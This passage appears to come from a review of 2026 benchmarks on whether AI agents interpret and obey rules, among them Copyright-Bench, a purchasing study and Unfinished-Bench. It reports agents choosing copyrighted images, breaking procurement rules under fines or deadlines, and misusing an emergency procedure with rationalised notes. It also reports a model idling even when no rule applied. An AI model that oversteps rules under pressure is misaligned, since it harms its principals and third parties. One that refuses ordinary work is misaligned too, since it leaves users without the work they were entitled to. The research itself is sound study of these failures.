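The last rule, on caution, matters most here, because anyone who tells an agent to take the most cautious course relies on a similar standard. The judges often disagreed about whether a reply was cautious. The best strategy, reading the parts of the rule so that they fit together, removed only a quarter of the disagreement. Keeping strictly to the words barely helped, at 0.55. In a separate test, one model applied each rule under all twelve strategies, and the rule on caution was among the five whose verdicts varied most. An instruction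 to be cautious therefore needs interpreting as much as the rules whose meaning it might be meant to settle.

No strategy was best for every rule, and some increased disagreement. For example, reading the rule on human control by its purpose raised disagreement from 0.64 to 0.66. Without a strategy, all five models tended to give the verdicts that a purpose-based reading would give, though this tendency was weaker or reversed for some rules.

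Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement much more. The researchers chose five rules on which one model's verdicts varied most between strategies, and had a smaller model reword them. Average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. But three of the five rewrites turned a duty into a ban. For example, one rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while its rewrite only required them not to promote or condone it. A recipe that never mentions torture meets the new rule but arguably not the old one, while a reply that opposes torture meets both. The new rule is laxer by set inclusion, although most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

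Another rewriting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges could easily agree on how to apply the new rule, but it had lost its purpose.

The study measures how much the judges disagree but not which are stricter. A researcher could use its data to check whether one strategy is the strictest for a given rule, meaning that all the other strategies accept every reply it accepts. Repeating this for each rule would show how often a strictest strategy exists, though only for the conversations tested.

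### Agents with a reason to break a rule

Other experiments use clearer rules and give an agent a reason to ignore them. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked 11 models to choose images for a website, printed merchandise and an investor pitch. The models chose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar-looking ones from a commercial library. The only reliable way to tell them apart was to open a file containing the copyright notice. Each model made each choice 240 times under four wordings: a neutral request, a reminder to respect copyright, a request to hurry, and a request to hurry and not worry about licences.

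With the neutral request, the models chose a copyrighted image between 38% and 50% of the time. A comparison group of people without legal training did so about 36% of the time. The reminder cut the models' rate to between 10% and 25%, and people's to between 0% and 7%. When the user dismissed licences, the four open-weight models chose copyrighted images more often than with the neutral request, at 52% to 67%. The seven proprietary models did so less often, at 20% to 38%, perhaps because even a dismissive mention of licences drew attention to them. In about 45 of 100 sampled violations, the agent had never opened the copyright file.

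The results measure carelessness more than willingness to infringe. They also come from models released by December 2025, which are no longer the strongest. Each model has a single violation rate, reported separately from its success at the task. The rate doesn't distinguish a loss to a photographer, who might miss out on a licence fee, from a loss to the agent's principal, who might face a lawsuit. Hui and colleagues also left out the cases in which lawyers would disagree, namely those involving other countries' laws and those in which fair use, the main exception in US copyright law, might plausibly apply.

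In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and order toner cartridges from one of five vendors. Three vendors charged $2,800 to $3,100 but lacked an environmental certificate. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800, were slower and had lower quality. Depending on the version, the instructions said that a state regulation on purchases above $1,000 "requires" certified vendors, said only that the regulation exists, or said that certified vendors are not mandatory but others "may cost us extra". The researchers also varied the fine and the chance of an audit.

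Across these conditions, the models chose a certified vendor between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Mentioning a small fine sometimes made them less likely to do so. When the rule said "requires" and the prompt mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. It complied 34% of the time with a $2,400 fine and an "unlikely" audit, and always with a large fine and a "likely" audit. Each condition had only 25 runs, but the drop is too large to be chance. Five other models always complied even with the small fine.

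The small fine equals the price difference between the cheapest certified vendor and the cheapest uncertified one, so breaking the rule saves money on average unless an audit is certain. Some models seem to have reasoned like Holmes's "bad man" once the prompt put a price on breaking the rule. The design doesn't show whether the size of the fine or the chance of an audit mattered more, because the two always rose together.

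Deadline pressure had the broadest effect. When the prompt mentioned the small fine and merely noted that the regulation existed, an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. The agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of violations across the study, so anyone who read that reasoning could have seen most of the violations.

In calculating the overall compliance rate, Okamoto and colleagues counted the choice of any uncertified vendor as non-compliant, even when the prompt said that certification was not mandatory. An agent that chose a cheap uncertified vendor in those runs broke no stated rule. The rate is therefore a flawed measure of strictness, because it mixes obedience to a binding rule with caution beyond what the rule requires. It is again a single number, and it leaves out the people whom environmental rules protect, since the only losses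 in the prompts are the company's own costs.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. They built 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations and ran twelve open models through them, 13,968 runs in all. In one version of each scenario, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the agent had to consult. In another, the user stated it in the instructions. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to see the task through and sent up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early.

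| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under pressure to finish, agents broke rules stated in documents at rates from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Almost none of this is explained by agents not knowing the rule, since in 98.3% of those violations it had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of violations, agents most often used an emergency procedure whose conditions the situation didn't meet. One agent wrote that the procedure was for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, then used it for something else. This looks like the rationalising that O'Keefe and colleagues want an outsider to be able to detect, and the agent's notes made it easy to spot.

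Lee and colleagues score each run by whether the agent changed something it should have left alone, so compliance is again yes or no. They sort the scenarios into seven kinds of harm, such as leaked data, unauthorised payments and disrupted services, which gives some idea of who might suffer. But in the scoring, leaking the record of a research participant who had withdrawn consent counts the same as cancelling a computing job. They also ran versions without any rule to check for excessive caution. One model, gpt-oss-20b, often did nothing even then, so part of its apparent obedience was a failure to do the work.

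### Testing agents on unsettled law

All three benchmarks offer the agent a safe option. Using a public-domain image infringes nobody's copyright, buying from a certified vendor complies with every version of the purchasing rule, and an agent in Unfinished-Bench can always stop. Hui and colleagues gave every task a lawful solution so that they could blame any violation on the agent. An agent that did only what every reading permits could therefore obey every rule in these tests without comparing readings. Adding disputes over fair use to Copyright-Bench would make the law less settled, but the public-domain images would still be safe.

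A test of unsettled law would need readings that require opposite actions. In one type of Unfinished-Bench scenario, a company must preserve mailboxes for a lawsuit. Suppose a privacy rule also required the company to delete old mailboxes within 90 days, and lawyers disagreed about which rule took priority. Stopping would no longer be safe, because keeping the mailboxes would break the law under one reading and deleting them would break it under the other.

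A yes-or-no score would then require the testers to decide the legal question themselves. They could instead score each action separately under each reading and record who would lose by it. Deleting the mailboxes might destroy evidence that the person suing needs, while keeping them would expose employees' private messages for longer. One agent might do better under the preservation reading and another under the privacy reading, and the testers could not combine these scores into a single ranking without first deciding whose loss mattered more.
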